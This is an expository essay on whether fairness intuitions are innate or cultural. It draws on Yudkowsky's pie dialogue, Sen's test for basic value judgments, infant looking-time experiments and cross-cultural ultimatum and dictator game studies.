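# Are Moral Intuitions About Fairness Innate or Culturally Made, and What Follows for Moral Disagreement?

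## What does it mean to call a belief about fairness fundamental or contingent?

A fairness intuition is a judgment that some division or treatment is fair or unfair, which a person reaches without working it out from a stated principle. People everywhere make such judgments, but some think a fair division gives everyone the same, while others think it rewards effort, meets need or respects rank. Psychologists and anthropologists dispute how far these judgments are innate and how far people learn them from their society. Philosophers dispute whether the answer helps us decide which judgments are correct. Both disputes rely on the words "fundamental" and "contingent", but different writers mean quite different things by them.

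In *The Bedrock of Fairness* (2008), the essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines three strangers, Xannon, Yancy and Zaire, who reach a forest clearing at the same moment and find a blueberry pie. Yancy proposes splitting it into thirds. Zaire demands half, with a quarter for each of the others, because Zaire is hungry. Xannon suggests that a fair way to settle the dispute is to average all three proposals. With two proposals for thirds and one for Zaire's split, Xannon and Yancy would each get 11/36 and Zaire would get 14/36.

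Nobody likes the averaging. Zaire complains that only two theories have been proposed and that Xannon has counted one of them twice. Equal weight for each theory would give Zaire 10/24 and the others 7/24 each. Yancy complains that the averaging rewards Zaire for asking for more. One reader of the dialogue noticed that if Xannon and Yancy each claim half for themselves too, the average goes back to thirds. So the three can't settle their disagreement by choosing a procedure, because they would first have to agree on which procedure is fair.

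### Like cases, and what makes them alike

All three could accept the principle that like cases should be treated alike and each person given their due. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025), this was the dominant view of equality from Plato and Aristotle until Rousseau challenged it in the eighteenth century. But the principle is purely formal, so it settles almost nothing about who should get what. Zaire can accept it because a hungry person and a full one are not alike, and Aristotle could accept it and still think that slaves and citizens should get different things.

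To get an actual division out of the formal idea, people have to add a substantive rule that picks out the feature that matters. The rule of equality picks out bare membership, so each of the three people gets a third. The rule of merit picks out what a person did or achieved. Yudkowsky's *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), which returns to the pie example, holds that thirds is the fair answer precisely because nobody did anything to earn the pie. The setup removes work and every other difference that might matter, leaving only division by three. One reader of the original dialogue objected that a fresh pie must have a baker, who is probably nearby and should decide. The objection is reasonable, since most things that people divide have a history. Equal division suits the pie in the clearing partly because the example leaves out the facts that other rules depend on.

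Zaire appeals to the rule of need, which bases each person's share on what they lack. Marx's formula for communism, that each contributes according to ability and receives according to need, also relies on this rule. One reader, Roland, first sided with Zaire but then asked whether the others should always get less if Zaire is simply bigger and always needs more food. Another reader argued against equal shares by pointing out that nobody thinks every person on earth should get the same dose of insulin, because diabetics need it and other people don't.

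The rule of rank bases a person's share on their place in an order. A reader called Leif imagined two tribes, one that shares equally and one that divides goods by a ranking of its members' "fitness". Each tribe's rule feels obvious to its members, even to those at the bottom of the ranked tribe. Both tribes accept the formal idea that like people should be treated alike, but they differ over which people count as alike.

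Equal shares also differ from equal standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates egalitarians who want people to get equal amounts of something from those who want people to relate as equals, without superiors and inferiors. A master who gives three servants identical slices of pie has divided it equally, but the servants are still not his equals. An unequal division can also treat people as equals. One reader asked what happens if one of the three people sharing the pie has swallowed poison and the pie is the antidote. We would expect people who think a stranger's life matters as much as their own to give that person the whole pie. In a harsher version from Yudkowsky's later essay, there is only enough pie to keep one person alive, so all three would die if they split it equally. A lottery would treat them as equals far better than equal slices would, because it gives each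 the same chance.

### Four senses of "fundamental"

Now suppose someone remarks that Yancy's preference for thirds is fundamental. That could mean any of four things, and each has its own opposite.

| "Fundamental" as | Meaning | "Contingent" as |
|---|---|---|
| Innate | It develops reliably in humans, who do not learn it from the fairness norms of their own society | Learned: people acquire it from those norms |
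| Universal | Every known society has it, whatever the reason | Local: some societies have it and others lack it |
| Basic | Its holder would keep it under any revision of factual beliefs | Derived: its holder would drop it if certain facts turned out differently |
| Objectively true | It holds whatever anyone thinks of it | Dependent on a standpoint: it holds, if at all, only relative to what some person or group thinks |

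Social scientists also call a norm socially contingent if it depends on a society's history and institutions and could have been otherwise. Such norms are usually learned and local, but they can spread widely. The seven-day week, for example, has spread to practically every country, though weeks could have had a different number of days.

None of these senses of "fundamental" implies another, though it can be tempting to infer one from another, usually "true" from "innate" or "universal". Favouring one's own group is probably the best example of a trait that may be innate and that people nonetheless reject. Children do it early, and it plausibly needs little teaching. Yet a referee who noticed a bias toward the home side would try to correct for it, as would most judges and teachers with a similar bias. A universal trait can also be learned. Every known society cooks, and each child has to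 learn how from someone. A rule of equal division could be universal in the same way, if people who need to split things without a fight keep arriving at it.

A belief can also be basic for a person while being both learned and local. A pacifist might have learned the conviction from pacifist parents, live among people who find it absurd, and refuse to give it up whatever the facts. The idea that all humans have equal moral worth is a more familiar example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the concept did not exist for much of history, while belief in natural inferiors was widespread. Most political theorists now start from equal worth and see no need to prove it, so a premise that modern egalitarians treat as basic is far from universal. Universal beliefs can also be false. For a long time, practically everybody thought that the sun went round the earth.

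Yancy asks the others to imagine that they had all grown up believing that men should get twice as much pie as women. If two of the three were men, they would split it 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and nobody would object. Yancy insists that this would still be unfair. Xannon asks where the unfairness could be if nobody thinks the split is unfair. Yancy's claim doesn't depend on whether a belief in equal shares is innate, and finding that no society had ever thought of equal shares would not refute it. Yancy is defending moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them.

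In a later essay, Yudkowsky sides with Yancy, arguing that it would be circular to define "fair" as "what everyone thinks is fair". The definition would have no content, like defining a number as whatever people think is a number. People's opinions about fairness must already be about something, and in the pie case he thinks it is a logical standard involving equal division. Given that standard, thirds is the right answer in the way that 6 is the right answer to 2 times 3.

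The argument defeats the circular definition, but it supports Yancy less than it first seems to. Zaire could define "division by hunger" just as exactly, and half might be the right answer by that standard. A precise standard guarantees a correct answer to a precise question, but it doesn't show that Zaire is mistaken to ask a different one. Yudkowsky more or less concedes this. He lists three possible sources of a disagreement about fairness: somebody has misapplied a shared standard, somebody has the facts wrong, or the parties have attached the word to different standards. In the last case, he thinks, they don't really disagree about fairness but want different things. Much of the philosophical debate about moral disagreement is over whether that is the right description of cases like Yancy and Zaire's.

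### Sen's test for a basic judgment

The most useful tool for working out which of those three cases applies comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1967), in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments*. Sen was arguing against the economist Lionel Robbins, who held that science can help people who disagree about means, but that a disagreement about ends comes down to "thy blood or mine". Mongin (2006), in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, observes that many economists still take it for granted that value judgments are not open to rational discussion, and credits Sen with opposing this view.

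Sen calls a value judgment basic to a person if no conceivable revision of factual assumptions would make that person revise it. Otherwise it is non-basic. The philosopher Hilary Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, reconstructs the procedure at length, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Take the judgment as its holder states it, and ask whether it would stand under all factual circumstances.
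2. Suggest a particular change in the facts, real or imaginary. Sen's example is someone who thinks that a rise in national income means a better economic situation. Would they still think so if the poor had become poorer and the rich a lot richer?
3. If the holder gives way, the judgment is non-basic. Look for the deeper judgment behind it, and for the factual belief that connected the two.
4. Do the same to the deeper judgment. Someone who says that the government should not let the money supply grow faster than output may be relying on a theory about inflation. Behind that stands the judgment that the government should not cause inflation, which may rest on further factual beliefs.
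5. Stop when no change in the facts moves the holder any more.

If someone would change a judgment in response to different facts, that judgment is not basic. A judgment they have kept under every set of facts considered so far may still not be basic, since nobody has considered every conceivable set. Sen concluded that some value judgments are demonstrably non-basic and none is demonstrably basic. This is a problem for Robbins, who was confident that a disagreement over the morality of charging interest, for instance, must be about ends.

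Most people who begin by dividing the pie into thirds will give up "everyone should get the same" in at least one of three cases: Zaire has not eaten for a week, Xannon baked the pie, or one of the three people will die without the whole of it. For them, the judgment is non-basic. They might retreat to "everyone should get the same unless there is a special reason otherwise", the usual form of egalitarian norms, but they would still have to decide what counts as a special reason. The insulin example suggests that something like "everyone's interests count the same" lies behind the norm. If so, their deeper commitment was to equal standing, which led to equal shares only because nobody knew of any relevant difference between the people.

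Even the belief that everyone counts equally seems to depend on factual beliefs about who has the trait that makes a being count. A reader suggested that Zaire might turn up with a dog and claim a share for it. Yudkowsky mentions the opposite error, of wrongly believing that Zaire has no experiences and so doesn't matter. Philosophers have looked for a trait that all humans share, even if in different degrees, and John Rawls proposed the capacity for a sense of justice together with a conception of a good life. Another candidate for a fundamental belief is therefore that all who have the trait count equally, whoever they turn out to be. Many people would consider this belief fundamental, but it's possible that they are wrong about their own beliefs.

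The test also applies to hierarchy, where it matters more. We could ask a member of Leif's ranked tribe whether superiors should still get more if the ranking turned out to reflect no real difference between people. Someone who defends the rule because the high-ranked are abler or wiser has a non-basic judgment, and evidence can undermine it. Historically, much hierarchy rested on claims of that sort, namely that women, slaves or the colonised were inferior by nature. In 1885 the Haitian scholar Anténor Firmin made two arguments against the anthropologists who measured skulls to rank the races. He argued that they chose their data to fit a conclusion they already held, which attacks the factual support for racial hierarchy. He also argued that no measurement could settle whether people have equal worth, which comes close to treating equal worth as basic. The first argument would not affect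 someone who thinks the king should get more simply because he is the king, and how many people think this way is an empirical question.

Someone can act against a judgment about fairness without giving it up, which makes the test harder to run. Sen also distinguished compulsive from non-compulsive judgments. A compulsive judgment in favour of an option commits a person to choosing it, whatever the reasons against it. A non-compulsive judgment gives a reason that other reasons can outweigh, as when someone finds one thing nicer than another but buys the other because it is cheaper. Suppose Yancy gives the whole pie to the poisoned traveller. Yancy may have decided that thirds would not be fair here, which shows that the judgment was non-basic. Or Yancy may still think thirds the fairer split but also think that saving a life matters more than fairness, in which case the judgment about fairness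 has not changed. An experimenter who sees only the final division can't tell which of these happened.

Putnam raises a more general doubt about the test, which assumes that we can change the facts while holding the values fixed. He argues that many ordinary words, such as "courageous" and "cruel", both describe and evaluate. "Need" looks like one of these words. The claim that Zaire needs more pie may state a fact, or it may already be a judgment about what Zaire ought to have. Mongin makes a similar point about poverty, predicting that economists would disagree about whether calling people with less than five dollars a day poor is a value judgment. With such words, it will sometimes be unclear whether a new description of the case has changed the facts or introduced a value. Still, the test has enough clear cases to work with, such as whether Zaire has eaten this week, which is a matter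 of fact.

### Intuition, norm and behaviour

Evidence about "what people think is fair" can be about intuitions, social norms or behaviour. An intuition is one person's judgment, as when Yancy sees the pie and dividing it into thirds seems right. A social norm is a rule that members of a group follow, expect others to follow and blame people for breaking. Behaviour is what people do with the pie, and one reader of the dialogue expected Zaire to have taken half by the end while the other two were still talking.

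An intuition about fairness and the matching behaviour can each occur without the other. Zaire may accept a third without thinking it fair, because the others outnumber Zaire two to one. This would be egalitarian behaviour without an egalitarian intuition. In the society Yancy imagines, the norm gives men double and everyone complies, but some of the women may privately think it wrong. A visitor who recorded only the size of each person's slice would not learn whether they did. People who sincerely hold an intuition also often fail to act on it when they have something to divide.

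Experiments on fairness measure different things. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses the offer, both get nothing. A generous offer may come from a sense of fairness or from fear of refusal, so offers record behaviour and are only indirect evidence of intuition. Impartial spectator experiments, in which a person with nothing at stake divides money between two others, come closer to measuring judgment because they remove self-interest. Surveys record stated opinions, which may simply repeat the local norm. Studies of infants mostly measure how long a baby looks at an equal or unequal division, which is evidence of what the baby expects but not obviously of what the baby thinks ought to happen. A finding that "people prefer equality" can therefore be sound and still reveal little about the kind of preference involved.

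People hope this evidence will help answer questions beyond psychology. If the preference for thirds is innate, does that count for it, against it, or neither? If Yancy learned it, and would have argued just as strongly for giving men double shares after a different upbringing, should Yancy trust it less? If Yancy and Zaire agreed on every fact and still disagreed about the shares, would one of them have to be mistaken? When a society that used to give men double shares starts giving everyone the same, has it corrected an error or only changed its habits? What would count as a good reason for the change?

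## Do infants expect fair division before anyone teaches them?

If an expectation of equal division is innate, babies should show signs of it before they have had much chance to learn the norms of the people around them. Babies can't say what they expect, and the youngest can barely reach for things, so developmental psychologists have mostly measured where babies look and for how long.

### How the looking-time method works

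The method assumes that babies look longer at events that violate their expectations. Buyukozer Dawkins, Sloane and Baillargeon (2019), in *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?*, used it with nine-month-olds. A baby sits in front of a puppet stage on the lap of a parent, who stays quiet with eyes closed. Two identical penguin puppets dance until a woman opens a window, brings in a plate and announces that she has cookies. The penguins answer "Yay, yay!" She puts one cookie in front of one penguin and the second either in front of the other penguin or next to the first cookie. She leaves, the penguins look down at their placemats, and all movement stops.

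Two hidden observers, who can see the baby but not the stage, then record how long the baby keeps looking at the frozen scene. The trial ends when the baby looks away for two seconds in a row or has looked for 45 seconds in total. Each baby sees only one ending, so the researchers compare the average looking time of babies who saw the equal division with that of babies who saw the unequal one.

Babies might look longer at the unequal ending for reasons unrelated to fairness, perhaps because they like lopsided scenes or two cookies side by side. To check this, the researchers repeat the scene with penguins that stay still and silent, like toys. A baby who just likes lopsided scenes should look longer at the unequal ending here too. Babies might also expect similar creatures to have similar things, regardless of how they got them. So in another control, the cookies are already on the placemats,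 under covers, and the woman only lifts the covers, which produces the same final scene without anyone handing anything out.

These controls can show that the babies are responding to an act of distribution between recipients that seem alive, but not what a long look means. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues note in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026) that a long look could express surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that the usual tasks rarely let researchers tell these apart. They write on behalf of ManyBabies, a consortium of over 800 researchers who repeat infant experiments across many laboratories.

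### The positive results

Sloane, Baillargeon and Premack (2012) had already run a similar experiment using giraffe puppets instead of penguins. They tested 48 nineteen-month-olds, 16 in each of three conditions, and showed each baby both endings three times. When the giraffes were lively, 12 of 16 babies looked longer at the unequal division, compared with 7 of 16 when the giraffes were motionless and 8 of 16 when the experimenter only lifted covers.

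Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues then tested 120 nine-month-olds in three experiments and 40 four-month-olds in a fourth. Ten babies saw each ending in each condition. Half of the nine-month-olds were in the control or comparison conditions. The table gives average looking times in seconds.

| Experiment | Age | Condition | Unequal | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloane and colleagues | 19 months | Lively puppets | 19.5 | 13.4 |
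| | | Motionless puppets | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| | | Covers lifted | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues | 9 months | Lively puppets, three experiments pooled | 22.8 | 14.7 |
| | | Motionless puppets | 14.3 | 16.4 |
| | | Covers lifted | 14.1 | 16.8 |
| | | Lively puppets, four cookies split 3:1 or 2:2 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| | 4 months | Lively puppets | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| | | Motionless puppets | 16.0 | 15.6 |

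The differences with lively puppets are large, at 1.26 standard deviations (Cohen's d) for the pooled nine-month-olds and 1.77 for the four-month-olds. But the nine-month-olds did not react when one penguin got three cookies and the other got one. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues suggest that four items may be too many for babies that age to track, that babies may at first notice only whether each recipient got something, or that they may need a bigger gap than three to one.

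Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues tried the 3:1 split because Ziv and Sommerville had reported in 2017 that six- and nine-month-olds looked about equally long at 3:1 and 2:2 divisions, while an earlier experiment with a 2:0 division had found an effect at ten months. One explanation was that babies learn to expect equal shares at around ten months, by watching the people around them. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues argue instead that babies have this expectation much earlier and that the 3:1 test was too hard for them. Their nine-month-olds reacted to 2:0 but not to 3:1, which is consistent with that explanation.

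But in a 2:0 division the losing puppet gets nothing, so babies might be reacting to somebody being left out. Gill and Sommerville (2023) avoided 2:0 for that reason in *Generalizing across moral sub-domains*. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues tried to deal with the problem by having the woman put the cookies on two placemats and slide one to each penguin, so that she gave both the same attention. The babies still looked longer when one penguin received an empty placemat. This method removes the difference in how often she approached each penguin, but one penguin still gets no cookies, which is probably the kind of exclusion that matters most. Gill and Sommerville found a reaction to a 5:1 division, in which both recipients got something, but their babies were between 14 and 27 months old.

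The result at four months matters most for innateness, because babies that young have seen so little of how people divide things. It is also the least secure, because it depends on twenty babies who saw lively puppets, ten for each ending. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues excluded ten other babies from the experiment. Six of these had looked for the full 45 seconds, and two had looking times more than three standard deviations from the average for their condition. All eight had seen the equal division, six of them with lively puppets, the combination for which the hypothesis predicts short looks.

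Excluding babies who never look away can be justified, since the trial ends before their full looking time can be measured. But putting back only the four who reached the limit with lively puppets, at 45 seconds each, raises the average for the equal division from 12.0 to about 21.4 seconds. The average for the unequal division is 25.1, so most of the difference disappears. The problem is milder in the experiments with nine-month-olds. All five babies excluded as outliers had seen the equal division, but the effect appeared in three separate samples.

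### Equal shares only for equal work

Whether babies in their second year expect equal shares seems to depend on the circumstances. In the second experiment by Sloane and colleagues, 21-month-olds watched two women playing with toys. An experimenter asked the women to tidy up and left the room. Either both women put toys away in transparent boxes, or one did all the work while the other kept playing. The experimenter came back, looked carefully at each box and gave each woman a sticker. Babies looked longer when only one woman had worked but both were rewarded. When the boxes were opaque, so that the experimenter couldn't know who had worked, the difference disappeared.

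So the babies expected each person to get one item in the first experiment and were surprised by that division in the second. In a similar study, Ying Wang and Annette Henderson showed 84 infants two puppets who worked together to reach a bowl of sweets and then divided them, according to the University of Auckland's *Infants as young as 17 months expect fairness and equity* (2018). The infants were sensitive to whether the puppets shared the sweets fairly.

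Other expectations are less egalitarian. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* (Surian, Parise and Geraci, 2025) reviews experiments in which toddlers expected a distributor to favour its own group when there wasn't enough for everyone. Toddlers also looked longer when somebody gave more to a subordinate character than to a dominant one. They may have expected the dominant character to get more, though Surian and colleagues point out that they may have been waiting to see how it would react to getting less. Either way, these experiments support an expectation of equal shares between recipients whom nothing distinguishes, and Yancy divided the pie into thirds for much the same reason.

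### The case for a core concept of justice

Surian and colleagues think that results like these reveal a "core concept" of justice, an early and possibly innate idea that helps children learn the rest of morality quickly. They start from the *Institutes of Justinian*, a sixth-century summary of Roman law, which defines justice as the constant will to give each person their due. From this definition they derive four features that a baby's concept should have to count as a concept of justice.

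The first is impartiality, and their evidence for it is mainly the looking-time results. The second is agency: only agents can be just or unjust, so a flood can be bad without being unfair. The controls with motionless puppets bear on this, and so do experiments in which the distributor fails. In one, ten-month-olds saw a distributor give a strawberry to one recipient and then try but fail to give a second strawberry, either to the same recipient or to the other one. They looked longer when a third character approached the distributor who had tried to give both to the same recipient. In two more studies, nine-month-olds and four-month-olds preferred the distributor who had tried to be fair, although neither distributor had succeeded. If these results hold up, babies respond to what the distributor meant to do as well as to who ends up with the strawberries.

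The third feature is obligatoriness, meaning that people can demand justice but only hope for generosity. Surian and colleagues say the evidence for this in babies is weak. The fourth is that people usually appeal to justice when their claims conflict, and for this they say there is no direct evidence. Babies of 10 to 13 months can represent a conflict between two agents, but nobody has shown that this ability is related to how they respond to divisions of goods. Surian and colleagues suggest that conflict may only be a common setting for thoughts about justice, in which case babies could have the concept without it. That might be right, but dropping the feature that lacks direct evidence makes the theory easier to satisfy.

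They also suggest that an early, universal principle of justice might be only the formal one that like cases should be treated alike. If babies start with this principle, it could develop into an egalitarian or a non-egalitarian norm, depending on which differences their society taught them to notice.

### Samburu, Kikuyu and Swedish babies

Nearly all of this evidence comes from babies in Western countries. In *Cross-cultural differences in early expectations about third party resource distribution*, Meristo and Zeidler (2022) compared babies in Sweden with babies from two Kenyan peoples, the Samburu and the Kikuyu. The Samburu are mostly semi-nomadic herders with strong hierarchies of age and sex. The Kikuyu, traditionally farmers, have weaker hierarchies and more exposure to Western schooling. Meristo and Zeidler expected Samburu babies to show the opposite pattern from Swedish babies,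 with Kikuyu babies in between.

Meristo and Zeidler tested 21 Samburu, 17 Kikuyu and 16 Swedish babies, aged 12 to 20 months. Each baby watched one short cartoon in which an orange circle with eyes carried two strawberries behind a screen and left them with two yellow triangles. When the screen disappeared, either each triangle had one strawberry or one triangle had both. Each combination of group and ending had nine babies on average, and Meristo and Zeidler had calculated that they needed at least eight.

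The Swedish babies looked longer at the unequal division (p = 0.017, d = 1.35), the Samburu babies looked longer at the equal one (p = 0.035, d = 1.01), and the Kikuyu babies looked about equally at both. The difference between the groups' responses to the two endings was also statistically significant (p = 0.008). Babies as young as one therefore seem to expect the kind of division that is normal where they live.

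Meristo and Zeidler are cautious about their own finding. They tested small samples from only three populations, and they measured only looking time, with no behavioural test. Nobody had established that longer looking means the same thing in different cultures. Western babies sometimes look longer at the outcome they expected when a task is difficult, so Samburu babies who found the cartoon hard to follow might have looked longer at the equal division because they expected it. Babies in all three groups watched the whole cartoon equally attentively, which is some evidence against this, but a baby can watch attentively without following the plot.

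The study also had no version with motionless triangles and none in which the strawberries were already in place, so the Samburu result could reflect a preference for balanced pictures. I expect that repeating the experiment with both controls and forty babies per group would quickly strengthen or weaken most of these doubts.

Even if the result holds, it doesn't settle whether an expectation of equality is innate. By 12 to 20 months, Samburu babies might have learned their expectation from scratch, or they might have started with an expectation of equality and lost it. Meristo and Zeidler say that the babies they tested may have been too old to show what they first expected. Testing Samburu babies at four months would help distinguish these possibilities.

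Their own explanation is that people in small communities deal with each other for years, so a share that looks unequal today may even out later, but a baby sees only today's share. If so, Samburu adults could care a good deal about shares evening out over time while their babies learned to expect unequal shares.

### Siblings and preschool

Researchers have also looked for effects of experience within Western societies. Ziv and Sommerville found that among babies of 12 to 15 months, those with older siblings looked longer at a 3:1 division than at a 2:2 one, while those without siblings did not. This would make sense if babies learn about sharing by watching it at home. But Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues found no such difference with the simpler 2:0 division, where thirty nine-month-olds with older siblings and thirty without both looked longer at the unequal ending.

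Meristo, Szepanski and Strid (2025), in *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers*, showed 54 Swedish 18-month-olds a cartoon in which a mouse delivers four bananas to two monkeys. The toddlers then saw a 3:1 and a 2:2 split side by side, and 35 (65%) looked longer at the unequal one. Having siblings made no significant difference, nor did how often parents talked about thoughts, wishes and feelings, but toddlers who attended preschool showed a stronger preference for looking at the unequal split (p = 0.033).

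Only 12 of the 54 toddlers attended preschool, and one month was enough to count as attending. Families who send a child to preschool early may differ from others in ways that affect the child. Preschool was also one of several factors tested, so one modest positive result could easily be chance. Randomly assigning children to preschool, as researchers have done with older children, would be a much better test. Still, the 42 toddlers who stayed at home showed no reliable preference for either outcome.

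### Do babies prefer people who are fair?

Lucca, Pospisil and Sommerville (2018), in *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy*, tested whether babies like people who divide things fairly, which is different from expecting people to do so. Fourteen 13-month-olds and sixteen 17-month-olds watched videos of one woman dividing crackers 3:3 and another dividing them 5:1. Each woman then appeared to drop a toy from the screen into a real box below, and the baby chose a box by crawling or walking to it. At both ages, babies tended to choose the box of the woman who had divided the crackers equally. The researchers excluded another 19 babies, 11 of them because they made no choice.

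Small studies of babies' choices have not always replicated. In the best-known study, from 2007, Hamlin and colleagues reported that babies preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who pushed it down. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the study with advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 babies chose the helper, the number expected by chance. The fourth ManyBabies project, with Hamlin among the researchers, then tested 1,018 babies aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories on five continents. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues report the results in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Of the babies tested, 567 gave usable data. In the main condition, 49.34% chose the helper. In a control condition, where characters pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, 55.85% chose the one who pushed it up. Neither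 figure differed reliably from chance.

This was a test of helping, so it doesn't refute any finding about sharing. It also measured reaching, while most of the fairness evidence measures looking, and the babies were younger than those who chose between the women with crackers. McMillan and colleagues say it is hard to know whether the preference for helpers is absent, the hill scene was a poor way to elicit it, or something else, possibly the pandemic, interfered. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a preference for the helper in a study that used a scene with a ball and measured looking.

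The project should still lower our confidence in the fairness results somewhat, especially those that depend on babies choosing a person. Those come from the same kind of laboratory, with samples no larger than the original hill experiment's. Surian and colleagues themselves ask for multi-laboratory replications of the fairness work.

### Expecting and requiring

If the looking-time results all hold up, a baby who looks longer at a 2:0 split than at a 1:1 split has predicted the equal one. Lucca, Pospisil and Sommerville point out that babies could make this prediction because they have noticed that people usually hand things out equally, without caring whether they do. Similarly, a baby who has only seen adults wear shoes outdoors might stare at one who is barefoot, but we wouldn't conclude that the baby thinks adults ought to wear shoes.

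Some experiments add praise or punishment to help test whether infants think people ought to divide things fairly. In one, 15-month-olds saw a fair and an unfair distributor side by side while a voice said things like "She's a good girl!" They looked longer at the unfair one, as if the praise didn't fit. When the voice scolded instead, they looked equally at both. In another, nine-month-olds looked longer when a character hit the fair distributor than when it hit the unfair one. But ten-month-olds in other studies looked longer when a newcomer approached the unfair distributor, whether to reward or to punish. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues think those babies may just have been keeping an eye on the unfair one. Surian and colleagues consider these experiments weak evidence that infants see fairness as an obligation, because people also reward and punish for reasons other than moral approval,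 such as dislike or a wish to control somebody.

Experiments by Gill and Sommerville show the difficulty. Babies first saw a woman either help somebody open a box or slam the lid shut. After she helped, they looked longer when she divided cookies 5:1 than when she divided them 3:3 (22.5 seconds against 13.5). After she slammed the lid, they looked about equally long at both, apparently because they no longer expected her to be fair. But an unkind person is still obliged to be fair, so what changed was their prediction about her behaviour. The babies might also have thought that she ought to divide the cookies equally, just as adults think that thieves ought not to steal but aren't surprised when they do. Looking times wouldn't show this, because they respond to surprise.

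Three-year-olds verbally correct people who break a rule of equal division, but they don't reliably follow the rule themselves. Sloane and colleagues describe an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds tended to take two sweets and leave another child none, rather than have one each. Surian and Margoni (2020), in *Children's Sense of Fairness as Equal Respect*, dispute a theory by the psychologists Engelmann and Tomasello that dates the sense of fairness to about this age. On that theory, fairness is a matter of respect between people, and children come to it by working with others.

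One of the three researchers behind the core-concept theory recalls taking his daughter Sofia to kindergarten when she shouted that it wasn't fair, because the teacher had favourites. He asked why the teacher, as the boss, shouldn't have favourites, and she answered that the other children would feel bad. Sofia was objecting to the favouritism, whether or not she had come to expect it. To look for something similar in babies, Surian and colleagues propose comparing how they react to people who do what adults see as a duty and to people who do more than that.

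## How much do fairness judgments vary between societies, and why?

If Meristo and Zeidler's small experiment holds up, babies in Sweden and among the Samburu of Kenya expect different divisions before they are two. With adults, researchers have better tools than looking times. They can give people in different societies real money to divide, either with someone else or between other people, and compare their choices.

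### Dividing a day's wage with a stranger

Two simple games have produced much of the evidence. In the dictator game, an experimenter gives a sum of money to two people who don't know each other's identity. One player decides how to split it, and the other gets whatever the first player offers. The ultimatum game is the same, except that the second player can refuse the offer, in which case both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would give nothing in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, they would offer the smallest possible amount, expecting a partner who also cared only about money to accept it.

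Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, ran these games with adults from 15 populations, including the Samburu, Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Tsimane farmer-foragers in Bolivia, fishing communities in Colombia, and wage workers in Accra and Missouri. The stake was one day's local wage. In the ultimatum game, the second player had to declare in advance which offers they would accept, in steps of 10% of the stake, so the researchers learned the lowest offer each person would accept.

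They also played a third-party punishment game. A bystander receives half as much as the other two players have to divide, and can spend a fifth of that money to punish the divider, who then loses three times the amount spent. If the stake is $100 and the divider keeps $90, a bystander who punishes pays $10 of their $50 and leaves the divider with $60. The person who was offered $10 still has $10.

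The table shows the lowest and highest average offers among the populations studied, as a percentage of the stake. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher offers were, other things being equal, in a community fully integrated into the market and among followers of a world religion.

| Game | Lowest average offer | Highest average offer | Full market integration | World religion |
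|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 26% | 47% | +17 | +6 |
| Ultimatum | 25% | 51% | +10 | +10 |
| Third-party punishment | 20% | 43% | +11 | about 0 |

Market integration means the share of its calories that a household buys rather than grows, hunts or catches. The average was 0% among the Hadza and 100% in Accra and Missouri. A world religion means Christianity or Islam, as opposed to a local religion or none. The estimates control for each player's age, sex, education, income and wealth, and for household and community size. In the dictator game, predicted offers are about 23 points higher in a fully market-based community with a world religion than in a subsistence community with a local religion. That difference is about as large as the gap between the least and most generous populations.

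The market estimate is more reliable than the religion estimate. It changed little when Henrich and colleagues controlled for continent, whereas the religion estimate disappeared. About 89% of the sample followed a world religion, and the few who didn't came from a handful of places, so the researchers couldn't clearly separate the effect of religion from the effect of living in those places. They call their conclusion about religion tentative.

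Market integration accounts for 52% of the variation between populations in average dictator offers, but there are exceptions. The Au of Papua New Guinea buy about 1% of their calories and still make fairly high offers. The researchers had noticed this in an earlier round of experiments, so they added a second New Guinean people, the Sursurunga, who also made fairly high offers. The model predicts individual behaviour much less well than population averages. With every factor included, it explains about 10% of the variation between individual dictators.

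People in larger communities were more willing to punish unfair offers. The model predicts that the most common response in a community of 50 is to accept any offer, even zero, and that in a community of 5,000 it is to reject anything below half. Henrich and colleagues suggest that small communities can rely on reputation, because everybody hears about a cheat, while larger ones need people to punish unfairness at their own expense.

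Henrich and colleagues compared two explanations of why people in large societies treat strangers fairly. One is that humans evolved among relatives and long-term partners, and mistakenly apply instincts suited to those relationships to people they'll never see again. The other is that large societies grew partly because they developed norms for dealing with strangers, which people then learned and came to care about. The smallest and least commercial societies gave strangers the least and punished low offers the least, which would be odd if fairness to strangers were a misapplied instinct. Henrich and colleagues conclude that experiments in industrial countries mostly reveal how learned norms interact with evolved psychology, rather than human nature by itself.

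Cross-cultural economic games give good evidence of how people treat strangers but weaker evidence about fairness in general. Players divide cash with anonymous partners, so they can't apply the rules they would use with a cousin, a neighbour or an elder. In a camp of forty people, those rules cover nearly all dealings. A Hadza player who keeps most of a day's wage from an unknown person may have strict ideas about sharing food in camp. The link between markets and fairness in these games is also a correlation. Trade might teach people to be fair to strangers, but people who are already fair to strangers might also find it easier to trade. The researchers' own theory is that markets and norms developed together.

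A study of 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in seven societies found a similar mixture of agreement and variation. One child in each pair could accept or refuse an unequal division of treats, and a refusal left both children with nothing. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies were refusing divisions that gave the other child more. Children in only three societies also refused divisions that gave *themselves* more, and they began doing so later in childhood.

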